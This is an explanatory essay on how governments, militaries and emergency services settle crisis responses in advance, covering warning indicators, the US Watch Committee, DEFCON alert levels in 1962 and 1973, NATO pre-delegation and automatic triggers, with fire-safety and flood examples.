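# Deciding in advance: pre-planned responses, pre-delegated authority and automatic triggers in fast crises

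## What can be decided before a crisis

Governments, armies and emergency services settle parts of their response to a crisis before it begins. They name the people who must receive a warning, define levels of readiness, delegate powers to subordinates, pass laws that attach a fixed response to a specified event, and keep plans on file. They do this because some dangers develop faster than a cabinet or a chain of command can deliberate, and leaders who have already decided a question do not have to decide it under pressure. The practice took much of its present form in the Cold War, when a missile attack would have left minutes for a reply. It now extends to sanctions law, disaster relief and the promises that developers of the most capable AI models make about their future systems.

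Leaders can receive good warning and still respond too late. *Surprise Attack* (Betts, 1982) recounts that European leaders received many signals before Germany attacked in the west. Stalin, too, had abundant warning of the invasion of June 1941, but believed he could avert it by avoiding defensive measures that Germany might find provocative. *(Re)defining Warning* (Proctor, 2023) quotes John Bird, a former US National Intelligence Officer for Warning, as saying in 2017 that "warning that comes too late is not warning, it is entertainment", and a prompt warning is no more useful if leaders take too long to decide what to do.

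### Detecting, deciding and executing

The response window is the time between the first detectable sign of a danger and the point after which acting no longer helps. Three intervals have to fit inside it. Detection time runs from the first sign until a warning reaches people with authority to act. Decision time runs from then until they give an order. Execution time runs from the order until the action takes effect. A response succeeds only if

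detection time + decision time + execution time < response window.

On this definition, detection time includes any time a report lies unread in an inbox. Cynthia Grabo, an early scholar of warning intelligence, treated it as an axiom that a warning does not exist until someone has conveyed it to the policymaker and the policymaker knows he has received it (Proctor, 2024). Decision time includes the time it takes to persuade the policymaker. Proctor's study of warning in the US intelligence agencies, *The Warning Renaissance*, repeats a retort attributed to Henry Kissinger: "You warned me, but you didn't convince me." Decision time also depends on who is entitled to act. An official with delegated responsibility can respond alone, while other responses have to wait for several parties to negotiate or agree.

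If a gauge upstream of a town shows the river rising 60 minutes before the flood cuts the only road out, the town has those 60 minutes to evacuate.

| The town's arrangements | Detecting (min) | Deciding (min) | Executing (min) | Total (min) | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor consults before ordering an evacuation | 10 | 30 | 30 | 70 | No |
| Order settled in advance | 10 | 0 | 30 | 40 | Yes |
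| Order settled in advance, warning takes an hour to arrive | 60 | 0 | 30 | 90 | No |
| Order settled in advance, evacuation is slow | 10 | 0 | 65 | 75 | No |

Settling the evacuation order beforehand saves the town the half hour it would have spent deciding. That is sufficient if the town has a good gauge and enough buses. But if a clerk reads the gauge only once an hour, the water may reach the road before anyone hears of it. If the evacuation takes 65 minutes, even an order given at the first sign would come too late. A faster decision would not help in either case, and the town would need a better gauge or a second road.

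Fire engineers use the same inequality to judge whether people can get out of a building. Shalabi's *Minimizing Evacuation Response Times in Fires* says the required safe egress time should be less than the available safe egress time. *Fire-safety engineering*, iTeh Standards' summary of an international technical report, adds a margin of safety and divides the occupants' part of the required time into recognising the alarm, responding to it and moving.

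*Improving Smoke Alarm Performance* (Cleary, 2014), a study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, estimates how long people need to escape a fire. It combines data from 18 full-scale fires in a mock apartment with a model of occupants trying to leave. In the model, half of the able-bodied occupants need more than 35 seconds after the alarm to wake, dress, collect their belongings and rouse others. Half of the elderly or mobility-impaired occupants need more than 55 seconds. They then walk at 1.05 metres a second in clear air and as little as 0.1 in thick smoke. The longest route, 55 metres back and forth between two bedrooms before the exit, would take under a minute at the higher speed and about nine minutes at the lower.

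So the three intervals are not independent. A late alarm leaves people less time to escape and also slows their escape, since they set out into more smoke. Cleary also notes that furniture containing polyurethane foam can burn so fast that some occupants don't have time to escape even when an alarm alerts them.

The time available for a response also varies widely. In these experiments, fires in foam chairs began to grow rapidly 2.5 to 20 minutes after researchers lit them with a flame, but chairs that began by smouldering took between about 80 minutes and three hours to reach that stage. Ionization smoke alarms reacted much more slowly than photoelectric ones to long smouldering fires and somewhat faster to flaming fires, so a detection time measured for one danger is a poor guide to another.

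Military planners work with warning times of very different lengths. The 2017 handbook of the US Defense Warning Network, which Proctor reproduces in part, places strategic warning months to years before a threat materialises, operational warning days to weeks before, and tactical warning hours before or less. Proctor would drop these fixed timeframes because cyber attacks, pandemics and border wars develop at such different speeds. He would instead ask how fast a particular threat can develop and when the people responsible for responding must decide. The Forge, an Australian defence website, reports that Australia's government has said it can no longer count on ten years of strategic warning. Over a period that long, carrying out a decision takes up most of the time, because building ships and training crews takes years.

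In war, unlike in the river town, the defender can know that an attack is possible without knowing when it will come. The signs of attack that outsiders can see most easily are large deployments and the movement of supplies, which often begin weeks or months ahead, according to CIA's *Strategic Warning*. Once these preparations are nearly complete, the enemy can attack more or less when he chooses. The defender therefore cannot check whether the inequality holds, and can only make his own side of it smaller.

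### Five things to settle beforehand

An office building with a fire alarm illustrates what people can decide in advance. The five devices below are ordered by how much choice they leave for later, from most to least.

An organisation can decide in advance who will be told about a danger without deciding how to respond. For example, a security guard may have a list of people to call when the alarm panel rings. The government equivalent is a watch centre, a permanently staffed office that alerts decision makers. Its staff track indicators, which are observable events or measurements that they expect to change before a specified danger arrives. A watch centre shortens detection time, especially the time between someone noticing a sign and someone with authority learning of it.

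Leaders can decide in advance which plans to have ready. A building owner, for example, has an evacuation plan and keeps floor plans for the firefighters. The equivalent in government is a contingency plan, a prepared set of responses that leaders can choose whether to use. It saves them the time they would otherwise spend inventing options, and if their staff have rehearsed it, they can also carry it out faster. But when time is short, responses that nobody prepared may be too slow to be real alternatives.

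Armed forces and civil authorities can decide before a crisis how ready their forces should be. A fire crew on duty beside its engine leaves sooner than volunteers who have to drive in from home. Authorities organise readiness through alert levels, each with a list of measures that staff take when someone in authority declares it. Readiness shortens execution time and leaves open whether to send anyone. It still limits some later choices, because the money and the crew's hours are spent even if no fire comes, and an adversary who sees forces preparing may react.

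Pre-delegation settles who may act. It authorises a subordinate in advance to take a serious action under stated conditions without asking again. For example, a floor warden may clear the floor without telephoning the owner. The owner has given up the chance to say no, but the warden still uses judgement and can leave everyone at their desks after deciding that the smoke is from burnt toast. Pre-delegation cuts decision time and often some detection time, because the warning does not have to travel as far.

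A fire brigade can decide in advance which alarms it will answer. London Fire Brigade's *Keeping Communities Safe* (2024) announced that from 29 October 2024 crews would stop attending automatic alarms in most non-residential buildings during the day unless a person also reported a fire. The brigade's *Automatic fire alarms policy* sets the hours at 7am to 8.30pm and exempts houses and flats, where crews go without confirmation. To decide whether to send a crew, staff ask the caller whether there is any sign of fire, whether anyone has investigated the alarm and what the building is for.

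This last device is an automatic trigger, a rule that requires a stated response when a stated event occurs, without a fresh decision on the merits. The person taking the call does not weigh whether a confirmed fire needs a fire engine. Somebody still has to establish that there is a fire, and many laws of this type likewise require a determination, an official finding that the triggering event has occurred. Some also contain a waiver, a legal power to suspend or skip the response. Officials who want their freedom back can put off the finding or use the waiver.

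The five are ordered by how much choice each leaves, not by how much is at stake. A warden's pre-delegated power to empty one floor comes later in the list than a decision to put bombers on alert, although less is at stake.

Organisations often combine the devices. In humanitarian work, "anticipatory action" means acting before a predicted flood or drought has done its full damage. According to Anticipation Hub's *What Is Anticipatory Action?*, it works best when the parties have agreed beforehand on the activities, on trigger thresholds or rules for deciding, and on funding that they can release quickly. Such an agreement combines a plan, a rule and a form of readiness, in this case the funding.

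A response can be planned in advance as an option, a commitment, a delegation or an automatic mechanism, and these four are easily confused. A building owner with an evacuation plan has an option. If he promises his tenants that he will clear the building at every alarm, he has made a commitment, but he must still give the order, and he can break his word and bear the consequences. If he lets the warden give the order, he has delegated the response. A sprinkler is automatic, since heat bursts a small glass bulb and releases the water without anyone deciding to. Despite their name, automatic triggers in law are closer to the promise than to the sprinkler, because officials have to carry them out and can delay or refuse. The same is true of an AI developer's if-then commitment, which is a promise to take a stated protective measure if a system reaches a stated capability.

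A response can also be partly automated. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and holds that designers can automate each to a different degree. A smoke alarm automates the sensing and leaves people to choose and act, while a sprinkler automates the whole sequence. The paper adds that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. Under the London rule, for example, somebody in an office with automatic alarms now has to check whether the alarm is real.

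### False alarms and misses

A false alarm is a response to a danger that does not exist, and a miss is a failure to respond to a real one. An order that comes too late to be effective counts as a miss, even if everyone involved believed the warning and followed the plan.

Automatic alarms accounted for 47,500 of the calls London Fire Brigade attended in 2025, about a third of all incidents, and fewer than one in a hundred calls from non-residential alarms turned out to be a fire. By asking for confirmation before it sends an engine, the brigade spares its crews many wasted journeys, but it also responds later to the rare office that is burning. Requiring more evidence from the same detector reduces false alarms but increases misses, and the right threshold depends on how harmful each error is and how common the real danger is. With an automatic trigger, someone has to choose that threshold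 in advance, without the details of the case that a person deciding in the moment would have.

Writers on intelligence disagree about whether a false alarm or a missed warning is worse for the person responsible for warning. R. V. Jones, who worked on technical intelligence for Britain in the Second World War, said that intelligence must "bark at the right time". Keith Clark thought that people forgive a false alarm much more easily than a failure to warn of something that happens. Others whom Proctor reviews say that either error can do damage, and that repeated false alarms make analysts and leaders less responsive. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, is more worried about leaders who wait for certainty. She uses Pearl Harbor and the Yom Kippur War of 1973 to argue that planners who count on an unambiguous warning gain a false sense of security.

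One error can also lead to the other. An adversary can hold realistic exercises so often that the signs of an attack come to look normal. Staying on high alert for weeks wears out a force's people and equipment, which some warning officers call alert fatigue. As Proctor describes their dilemma, the alert eventually becomes too hard to sustain, and the attack comes as soon as the forces stand down.

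## Watch centres and lists of warning signs

Watch centre staff have to know what to look for. In about 1948, American intelligence agencies began listing things the Soviet Union might do before starting a war. Grabo (2002), in *Anticipating Surprise*, explains how they made these indicator lists and how limited their use was on their own. The Watch Committee judged for the US government whether an attack was coming, and Grabo was a senior researcher for it throughout its existence, from 1950 to 1975.

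### Building an indicator list

Analysts start with an action they fear, such as an invasion, and work back to the steps the adversary must take first. At a minimum, an army about to attack has to supply its troops, move them or put them on alert, and issue the order. Analysts add further steps from what they know of the adversary's military doctrine and how it behaved in its most recent crisis. Grabo thought that theory could not replace watching a country prepare for war, and analysts refined their lists for the Soviet bloc after it invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968. They also split broad steps into smaller, observable ones, so "mobilization of manpower" might become a dozen items.

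In *The Monitoring of War Indicators*, a declassified account of the American system, Patton adds some questions for people drawing up a list of warning signs. Which steps would a government take only, or most probably, after deciding to fight? What evidence will analysts accept that a step is under way? How will they tell a precaution from a preparation for attack? Analysts who settle these questions in a quiet period have less to argue about in a crisis. Patton and Grabo both distinguish an indicator, the step that analysts expect, from an indication, the evidence that the adversary is taking it.

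The next task is to give each item to someone who can see it, so Patton's colleagues planned separate lists for separate observers. Embassy staff in Moscow would look for closed underground stations and fire engines missing from their usual places, either of which might confirm a suspicion that the city was preparing for an attack. Train passengers would have a list of things visible from the window. Other lists would name units for which any activity would matter, such as an air transport unit that analysts suspected did nothing but ferry nuclear weapons.

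An observer can only report a change if he knows what is normal. According to Proctor, the Defense Warning Network, the US military's current warning system, therefore has analysts write a "statement of normalcy" when they develop indicators. He finds that writers on the subject largely agree that a good indicator should be timely, observable, valid, reliable, stable and unique. The missing fire engines are easy to observe but not unique, because a large warehouse fire would also empty the station.

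Patton's group sorted indicators into four stages, from long-range to immediate, hoping to judge how close a war was. Most later lists dropped the stages. A step that looks last-minute does not show when the attack will come. Grabo explains that some of the Soviet units that entered Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had moved to the border on 7 and 8 May and waited there for more than three months, whereas in 1956 the Soviet army made all its preparations for crushing the Hungarian revolt in a few days.

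### From a sighting to a warning

The members of the Watch Committee were senior officers from the main intelligence agencies. Their permanent staff of 25 worked at the National Indications Center, where an intelligence officer was on duty at all hours. In normal times the Committee followed a weekly cycle, which Patton sets out in detail. If an embassy official's report of missing fire engines reached Washington on a Friday, it would have moved through the cycle like this:

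| Day | What happened to the report |
|---|---|
| Friday to Monday noon | The Center and the agencies screened it along with everything else that had come in |
| Monday afternoon | The Center's staff drew up a draft agenda |
| Tuesday | Each agency reviewed the evidence and chose what to take to the Committee |
| Wednesday morning | The Committee met for two to three hours and drafted its conclusions at the table |
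| Wednesday afternoon | Members cleared the conclusions with the US Intelligence Board, and the Center sent them to officials |
| Thursday | Agencies commented on the longer written report |
| Friday | The Center distributed the printed report |

So five days might pass before a senior official read a conclusion that took account of the fire engines. In a crisis the Committee could move much faster, and it occasionally sent a conclusion to the White House less than an hour after its members were called to meet. Patton partly credits the weekly routine for this speed, because people who had argued over minor questions every Wednesday could agree quickly on a major one.

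But the hour began only when the Committee was called together, which could not happen until the report reached Washington. The United States sends its most urgent reports as CRITIC (short for critical intelligence) messages, which go ahead of other traffic. Patton says the agencies had cut transmission times for "a few highly select messages" from the field, while other warning information too often met "completely unacceptable" delays. A report of missing fire engines is unlikely to have qualified for the faster handling.

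A reform in 1975 shortened the route for urgent warnings to the president. According to the CIA's *Changes in the Strategic Warning Mechanism* (1975), a Strategic Warning Staff with ten analysts replaced the Committee and its Center on 3 March. The head of the staff normally sent a warning notice to the Director of Central Intelligence, who then told the president. When time was short, the head of the staff could send the notice straight to the president and the National Security Council, with a copy to the Director.

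The Defense Warning Network now grades its warnings by watch condition, or WATCHCON. WATCHCON 4 means that the conditions for a crisis exist, 3 that a crisis is possible, 2 that it is probable and 1 that it is imminent. The scale describes analysts' view of the danger, and the armed forces use separate alert levels for their own readiness. In the Network's model, as Proctor describes it, leaders have the most time to prevent a crisis at WATCHCON 4, when the evidence is most ambiguous. By WATCHCON 1 the danger is much clearer, but there is little time left to act.

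### Judgement and persuasion

In Grabo's account, people used the lists less systematically than the design intended. Some collectors never received one, and others treated it as just another document to keep in the safe. Analysts at headquarters probably had a copy in the office but seldom looked at it. She suspected that analysts benefited most from writing the lists, because the work forced them to think through an enemy's preparations in detail.

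She mainly argues that warning is a judgement that no count of indicators can supply. Ticking off items on a list, she writes, "has never produced warning, and it never will." Even a country mobilising for a major war will take only a small fraction of the steps on a full list, and collectors will see only a fraction of those. They are especially likely to miss the final steps before an attack. A low count may therefore mean that little is happening or that little is visible. New indications can even stop appearing ten days or two weeks before an attack, so a reader of the daily reports thinks the danger is receding.

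Counting warning signs also treats them as equally important. Grabo compares the analyst's task to a trial, in which a jury may acquit despite a mass of evidence or convict on a few strong facts. She thought an extraordinary build-up of forces was often the best single sign that a state intended to attack, and that no number of lesser signs would make up for ignoring it. Analysts could give each indicator a weight, and people suggested to Patton that an electronic device might then produce a "temperature" reading and predict where and when danger would arise. He hesitated because the weights would themselves be uncertain judgements. Adding them up would only have made those judgements harder to see.

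Analysts can also reach the right judgement and fail to pass it on. *Indications and Warning Analysis Management System (IWAMS)* (Clarkson, Krasno and Kidd, 1980), a study for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, draws on about two months of observing American warning centres. It describes two main failures: analysts do not finish the analysis, or they finish it but give no adequate warning. Grabo had seen a version of the second failure, in which editors and other agencies added so many qualifications that the analyst's meaning disappeared.

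Proctor's 2024 study puts even more weight on the person who receives the warning. He coded the literature on warning, interviewed 11 people in US intelligence and drew on a workshop with about 25 more. Two of his seven principles are that a warning must leave leaders enough time to make and carry out a decision, and that it must seek to persuade them. These aims conflict because an earlier warning leaves more time but rests on weaker evidence. Leaders who ask to hear of problems as soon as possible also complain when a warning is too uncertain.

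Proctor also found disagreement about what makes a warning successful. Older writers, Grabo among them, held that a warning has failed unless it leads to action. The practitioners he consulted overwhelmingly said that it should prompt a decision, which may be a decision to do nothing. He sees merit in their view because intelligence officers are not supposed to recommend policy, and an officer who has to get leaders to act comes close to recommending it. The practitioners' standard is also fairer to watch staff, who do not control what leaders decide. But if their duty ends once a leader has decided, they have less reason to go back and press him when they think he is wrong.

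### Three warnings and what leaders did

A correct warning may achieve little, as it did in the Korean War. American forces first detected Chinese troops in Korea around 26 October 1950. On 15 November the interagency committee then responsible for such assessments warned that China would probably intervene on a large scale. Grabo calls this warning substantial, although it could have been clearer. In the eleven days before China launched its main offensive on 26 November, nobody ordered the advancing UN forces to halt or prepared defences against a Chinese attack. Grabo says that nobody can establish who read or believed the warning, and that a single staff officer could have changed the outcome by convincing General MacArthur, the commander.

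Before the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, the intelligence agencies had plenty of reliable information about the Soviet build-up. Davis writes in *A Watchman for All Seasons* that several weeks before the invasion, the warning staff judged the Soviet Union militarily ready to intervene if the Kremlin considered it necessary. He presents this as a satisfactory example of what strategic intelligence can deliver. Grabo would probably have disagreed, since she warns that telling leaders an adversary can act "if he chooses" may reassure them that he has not yet made up his mind. She also reports that some important evidence never reached senior intelligence officials, partly because there was so much of it but more because analysts misjudged what it meant. Many in the agencies argued that summer that international condemnation would deter Moscow.

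The CIA's own warnings were more specific. Radio Prague's *CIA clearly warned of Warsaw Pact invasion in 1968*, a report on some 500 documents released by the agency, says that the CIA warned of the build-up on 2 August and said an invasion could come two weeks later. On 20 August the agency noted that Soviet leaders had cut short their holidays for an emergency meeting, and thought this was probably connected with an invasion. President Johnson rejected this interpretation, and the troops crossed the border that night. His mistake did the United States little harm because, as Grabo notes, the invasion did not threaten NATO and called for no military response. Rejecting a similar warning about an attack on West Germany would have been far more serious.

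Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, beginning the war in which American nuclear forces later went on alert. Grabo lists the Egyptian attack with Korea, Suez, Hungary and Czechoslovakia as crises in which American analysts had enough indications, but too many people "could not or would not believe them." If she is right, a longer list of warning signs or more intelligence collectors would not have helped much in 1973.

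### Routine and deception

One criticism of indicator lists is that people stop noticing what they watch every day. Davis recalls that American intelligence repeatedly warned of North Korea's intentions in the year before the North invaded the South in June 1950. Each time, the movements north of the border had turned out to be preparations for manoeuvres, and those in June looked much the same. Analysts' sense of what is normal also changes. The Soviet navy had no permanent squadron in the Mediterranean before 1967, but soon afterwards analysts took one for granted.

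The watch staff's own procedures can become a ritual. By 1975 the Watch Committee had been criticised for years but, according to the CIA memorandum, had never really changed how it worked. One complaint was that its reports gave only the "least common denominator" of the agencies' views. Proctor adds that people outside a warning team may assume the team will catch everything, and so stop looking themselves.

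An adversary who guesses which signs are on the list can hide them. When East Germany closed the border through the middle of Berlin on 13 August 1961, Western intelligence had better sources there than anywhere else in the communist world. Analysts had studied the indications carefully, but these pointed to the closing of the routes into Berlin from the surrounding country. A year later the Soviet Union sent thousands of soldiers and whole missile regiments to Cuba without a visible sign at home. The West noticed only because the soldiers and missiles had to travel by ship.

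Grabo accepts all this but replies that analysts should presume from the start that the adversary will try to surprise them. She wanted specialists who worked only on warning and kept a chronology of every oddity, dated by when it happened rather than when the report arrived. They would keep a puzzling report until someone had properly explained it. A large military operation disrupts so many parts of a country's life that its leaders are unlikely to hide every trace, although the traces may be far apart. In 1962 one group of analysts was studying the Soviet Union and Berlin and another Latin America, and for the most part neither saw that the Soviet Union's odd behaviour over Berlin might be connected to Cuba. As for the ritual, the new staff of 1975 could publish their own interpretation and record major disagreements, so they no longer needed wording that everyone could accept.

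This is a good answer when an attack takes months to prepare, but a much weaker one when the attacker has little to prepare. Davis conceded that a surprise attack with missiles alone might produce virtually no indicators. Patton already saw that the time between an enemy's decision and its attack was shrinking, and that there was less observable activity beforehand.

Within those limits, a watch centre can greatly reduce detection time. The Watch Committee's emergency procedure cut the committee's share of that time from days to under an hour. Faster detection may not shorten the time leaders take to decide, however. In Korea, leaders let eleven days pass, and The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* argues that the policy response also fell short of the accurate American warning before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

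## Alert levels and the measures attached to them

After a president accepts a warning, orders still have to reach thousands of bases, ships and missile crews. Armed forces save time by writing most of those orders before a crisis and attaching them to a few alert levels. When someone declares a level, every unit immediately starts on its own list of measures. The best-documented scale is the US military's system of defence conditions, or DEFCONs.

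### One scale for every command

Until 1959 American commands used different sets of readiness conditions. This could have caused great confusion in an emergency, according to an official history by NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command. Communications had already gone wrong during a joint air-defence exercise called Top Hand, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Go To DEFCON 3*. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed services, approved a uniform scale on 25 August 1959 and brought it into force on 1 November. They wanted to give commands clear direction and see quickly how ready each one was. The Aviationist's *A Brief History of the DEFCON System* (2025) quotes their description of each level.

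| Level | Exercise name | The Joint Chiefs' description, in brief | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEFCON 5 | Fade Out | Normal readiness, which forces can sustain indefinitely | Routine training and equipping |
| DEFCON 4 | Double Take | Closer intelligence watch on the area of tension | Tighter security, more surveillance |
| DEFCON 3 | Round House | Some forces go above normal readiness | Commanders cancel leave, recall troops and prepare units to move |
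| DEFCON 2 | Fast Pace | A further increase, short of the maximum | Bombers carry nuclear weapons and some stay in the air |
| DEFCON 1 | Cocked Pistol | Maximum readiness to carry out war plans | All forces prepare to fight at once |

An alert level sets a degree of readiness, and each command plans its own way of reaching it. At DEFCON 3, a missile officer opens a safe, while an artillery unit may load ammunition onto trucks. Commanders can add their own measures within limits.

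A level can also change what a unit is allowed to do. In March 1959 NORAD asked the Joint Chiefs to let interceptors in Alaska fly with nuclear rockets during "Increased Readiness", a state that covered DEFCON 3 and DEFCON 2 on the new scale. It argued that Alaska was too close to the Soviet Union to wait for a higher level. The Joint Chiefs agreed that December to let the interceptors carry the weapons, but separate rules governed who could order a pilot to fire them.

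The president, the defence secretary, the Joint Chiefs and senior field commanders set the alert levels together. They can raise the level for the whole world, one region or one branch of the forces, and some commanders have put individual units on alert themselves. Smithsonian magazine counts four worldwide increases since 1959 and at least a dozen limited ones. Commands are at different levels because a threat may affect only some of them, and because staying ready is tiring and expensive.

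In August 1976, North Korean soldiers killed two American officers who were supervising the trimming of a tree in the Demilitarized Zone between the two Koreas. The United States raised its forces in South Korea to DEFCON 3. Hundreds of trucks moved artillery and ammunition to bunkers near the zone, and crews of Nike-Hercules anti-aircraft missiles switched to ground targets. The crisis was mostly over within three days.

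Alert levels become more complicated when allies share forces. NORAD's forces were partly Canadian, so the Joint Chiefs let it tie its own readiness conditions to the American ones. Under an agreement that took effect on 2 October 1959, the two governments would consult before raising NORAD's readiness in a period of international tension. Canada had reason to want a say, because its officials were growing anxious that overflights by nuclear-armed American bombers might trigger a war, according to *Alerts, Crises, and DEFCONs* (2021), the National Security Archive's study of declassified records.

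### Strategic Air Command in October 1962

Strategic Air Command (SAC) operated the American nuclear bombers and long-range missiles. Since July 1961 it had kept half its bombers and tankers on the ground with crews ready to take off, so it could raise its readiness quickly when the United States found Soviet missiles in Cuba.

On 21 October 1962 the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1962) telegraphed their commanders that DEFCON 3 would take effect worldwide when President Kennedy announced a blockade of Cuba, probably the next evening. They wanted to deter a Soviet military response. They also told commanders to avoid actions elsewhere that might seem provocative or alarm civilians.

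General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, wanted to start sooner. His memo of 22 October, *Additional Decisions* (U.S. Air Force, 1962), proposed that SAC begin at noon that day, hours before the speech. SAC would "quietly and gradually" put an eighth of its bombers in the air, a measure he expected to be in full effect by the following afternoon. It would also start to disperse its aircraft, and its forces would reach a "maximum readiness posture" by noon on 23 October. The National Security Archive notes that SAC translated this phrase into DEFCON 2.

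Strategic Air Command's history of its alert operations (1991) confirms that the build-up began before Kennedy spoke. Battle staffs went onto 24-hour duty, and commanders cancelled leave and recalled personnel. Crews flew B-47 bombers to other airfields and loaded nuclear weapons onto every bomber.

Accounts differ on when SAC reached DEFCON 2. Burr's *Declassified SAC History Recounts Nuclear and Intelligence Operations during Cuban Missile Crisis* puts it within hours of the speech, the Federation of American Scientists' *DEFCON DEFense CONdition* on the day after, and other histories on 24 October, the day the blockade began. Most other American commands stayed at DEFCON 3, and the US air forces in Europe did not reach even that level.

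By 24 October, according to Burr, SAC had 1,436 bombers, 145 missiles and about 2,900 nuclear weapons ready to strike Soviet targets, with 65 armed bombers in the air at any moment. The missiles took longer to prepare because crews had to deal with maintenance and the supply of liquid oxygen. *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Norris 2012) shows the number of operational long-range missiles rising from 132 on 22 October to a peak of 182 on 3 November. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had agreed to remove his missiles from Cuba six days earlier, on 28 October. SAC stayed at DEFCON 2 until 21 November and returned to DEFCON 4 only on 27 November.

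### The worldwide alert of October 1973

The next worldwide alert came in the third week of the war that Egypt and Syria had begun against Israel. On 24 October 1973 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, told Washington that the Soviet Union might send troops on its own to enforce a ceasefire. American intelligence reported that seven Soviet airborne divisions were on alert. Late that night Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, and a small group of officials decided to move American forces to DEFCON 3.

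The order travelled very fast, as the title of Commanders Digest's *Global Alert in Less Than Three Minutes* (1974) indicates. Carrying it out took much longer, according to accounts collected by Smithsonian magazine. In an underground launch centre in Montana, Bruce Blair and a fellow officer decoded the message, checked that the blast doors were shut, and laid their launch keys and code cards on the console. This saved a little time later, and Blair says it also put them in the right frame of mind. By contrast, Ed MacNeil, a bomber pilot in New Hampshire, got a call at 1.30 in the morning, and his aircraft was not ready until 6.30 that evening.

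The procedures caused MacNeil's difficulties. At seven in the morning he and his navigator collected the secret folders with their war orders. Until the bomber was formally on alert, nobody could hold a folder without another officer present, and since there were only two of them, neither could sleep or go to the lavatory alone. By his account they had slept less than two hours in the previous 36, and might soon have had to fly to another base in poor weather, with their aircraft more heavily loaded than he had ever flown it.

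Strategic Air Command (SAC) discovered during a real alert that its plan required more generals than it had. Its annual history describes how DEFCON 3 obliged it to assign five generals to airborne command posts at its Nebraska headquarters and to send three more to Ellsworth, a base in South Dakota, while other duties also required generals (Strategic Air Command, 1974). SAC therefore let them stay at their usual posts beside a telephone. That worked at headquarters, but the operations chief, General Ray Sitton, concluded that the absence of generals at Ellsworth would have hindered some launches if anyone had ordered them. In December SAC cut the requirement to six generals and specified which posts they would come from.

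Commands came off alert at different times. SAC and the continental air defence command returned to normal on 26 October, most American forces in Europe on 31 October, and the Sixth Fleet, which had been facing Soviet warships in the Mediterranean, on 17 November.

Historians disagree about Nixon's part in the decision and about the alert's effect. The Nixon Foundation (2014) quotes President Nixon's memoirs, in which he recalls telling his chief of staff that the situation called for action, "even the shock of a military alert". Burr and Kimball (2022), in *Nuclear Threats and Alerts*, write that Nixon took no part because he was drunk, and that Kissinger and his colleagues overreacted to a bluff. The Soviet Union did not send troops, but if Brezhnev never meant to, the alert had little effect on that outcome.

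A ready-made package can also bring unnecessary measures. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Pentagon went to DEFCON 3. Blair told Smithsonian magazine that it did so because this was the quickest way to secure the perimeters of military bases. The same order also restricted the movements of the president and vice president, shut the blast doors of NORAD's mountain headquarters and put nuclear bomber and missile bases on short notice, all of which were of little use against hijackers.

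### NATO: permission to prepare

NATO's alert measures have to fit around its member governments, which decide by consensus in the North Atlantic Council and keep most of their forces under national command until they hand them over. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the allies created a spearhead force of about 5,000 soldiers, whose leading units were meant to be able to move within two or three days. In 2015 they also authorized NATO's top military commander, the Supreme Allied Commander Europe, to "alert, stage and prepare" troops without waiting for the Council's decision. He could assemble people and equipment for departure, but deploying them still required the Council's agreement.

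Having soldiers prepare while the Council deliberates saves time without making the Council any faster. If a battalion needs three days to pack and the Council needs three days to agree, doing both at once saves three days, and the battalion can unpack if the Council says no.

Russia invaded Ukraine early on 24 February 2022. The Council met that day and activated NATO's defence plans at the request of the supreme commander, General Tod Wolters. This gave him more authority to move forces, within limits the governments had agreed. On 25 February the allies' leaders announced that they were deploying parts of the NATO Response Force, the larger pool to which the spearhead belonged. It was the force's first deployment for collective defence. French troops began to arrive in Romania within days. A month later about 40,000 troops were under direct NATO command in the east of the alliance.

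Some of the earliest reinforcements did not depend on NATO's plans. The United States put 8,500 soldiers on heightened alert on 24 January 2022, and in early February it sent paratroopers to Poland and moved about 1,000 soldiers from Germany to Romania. It needed only the host countries' consent to do this, and it had months of warning. NATO's response that February shows that the Council can act within a day when an invasion is plainly happening and many preparations have already begun. It is weaker evidence of how fast the Council would act on an ambiguous warning.

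### Colours for the public

In March 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks, the US government introduced a colour-coded scale for the risk of terrorism, which ran from green through blue, yellow and orange to red. Federal agencies had to prepare protective measures for each colour, but states, cities and companies could choose whether to do so. The public learned little except that they should be more vigilant.

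The government raised the whole country to orange five times between September 2002 and December 2003, and never lowered the level below yellow. During the orange alert of February 2003, officials suggested that households keep plastic sheeting and duct tape in case of a chemical attack, and some shops sold out of them. The announcements seldom named a place or a type of target, so police chiefs in Kansas and New York alike usually couldn't tell whether to pay for extra patrols. Missile officers had a binder of instructions to follow at DEFCON 3, but commuters had no comparable instructions for an orange alert.

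Later alerts were narrower. One in August 2004 covered financial institutions in New York, northern New Jersey and Washington, and the only use of red, in August 2006, applied to flights from Britain. In April 2011 the Department of Homeland Security replaced the colours with alerts that describe the particular threat, recommend what people should do and have an expiry date.

### When one alert sets off another

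Raising readiness does not always make a country safer, because the alerts of two nuclear powers can interact, as Sagan (1985) argued in *Nuclear Alerts and Crisis Management*. Suppose one side disperses its bombers so that they would survive an attack. The other side's analysts have bomber dispersal on their list of warning signs, so they advise their leaders to take precautions. The first side detects those precautions and concludes that it was right to worry. Both governments are now closer to being able to attack, though neither has decided to.

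Parts of this sequence have happened. On 23 October 1962, the day after Kennedy's speech, the Soviet Union cancelled military leave and stopped discharging men from its missile, air defence and submarine forces. In 1973 the reported alert of Soviet airborne troops helped bring about the American alert. In November 1983 a Soviet air army responded to a NATO nuclear exercise with an alert that included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence officer in Europe, saw signs of this and decided against escalating. The National Security Archive's *Able Archer War Scare "Potentially Disastrous"* (2021) quotes his later question about what might have happened if American forces had begun "a precautionary generation of forces" in reply.

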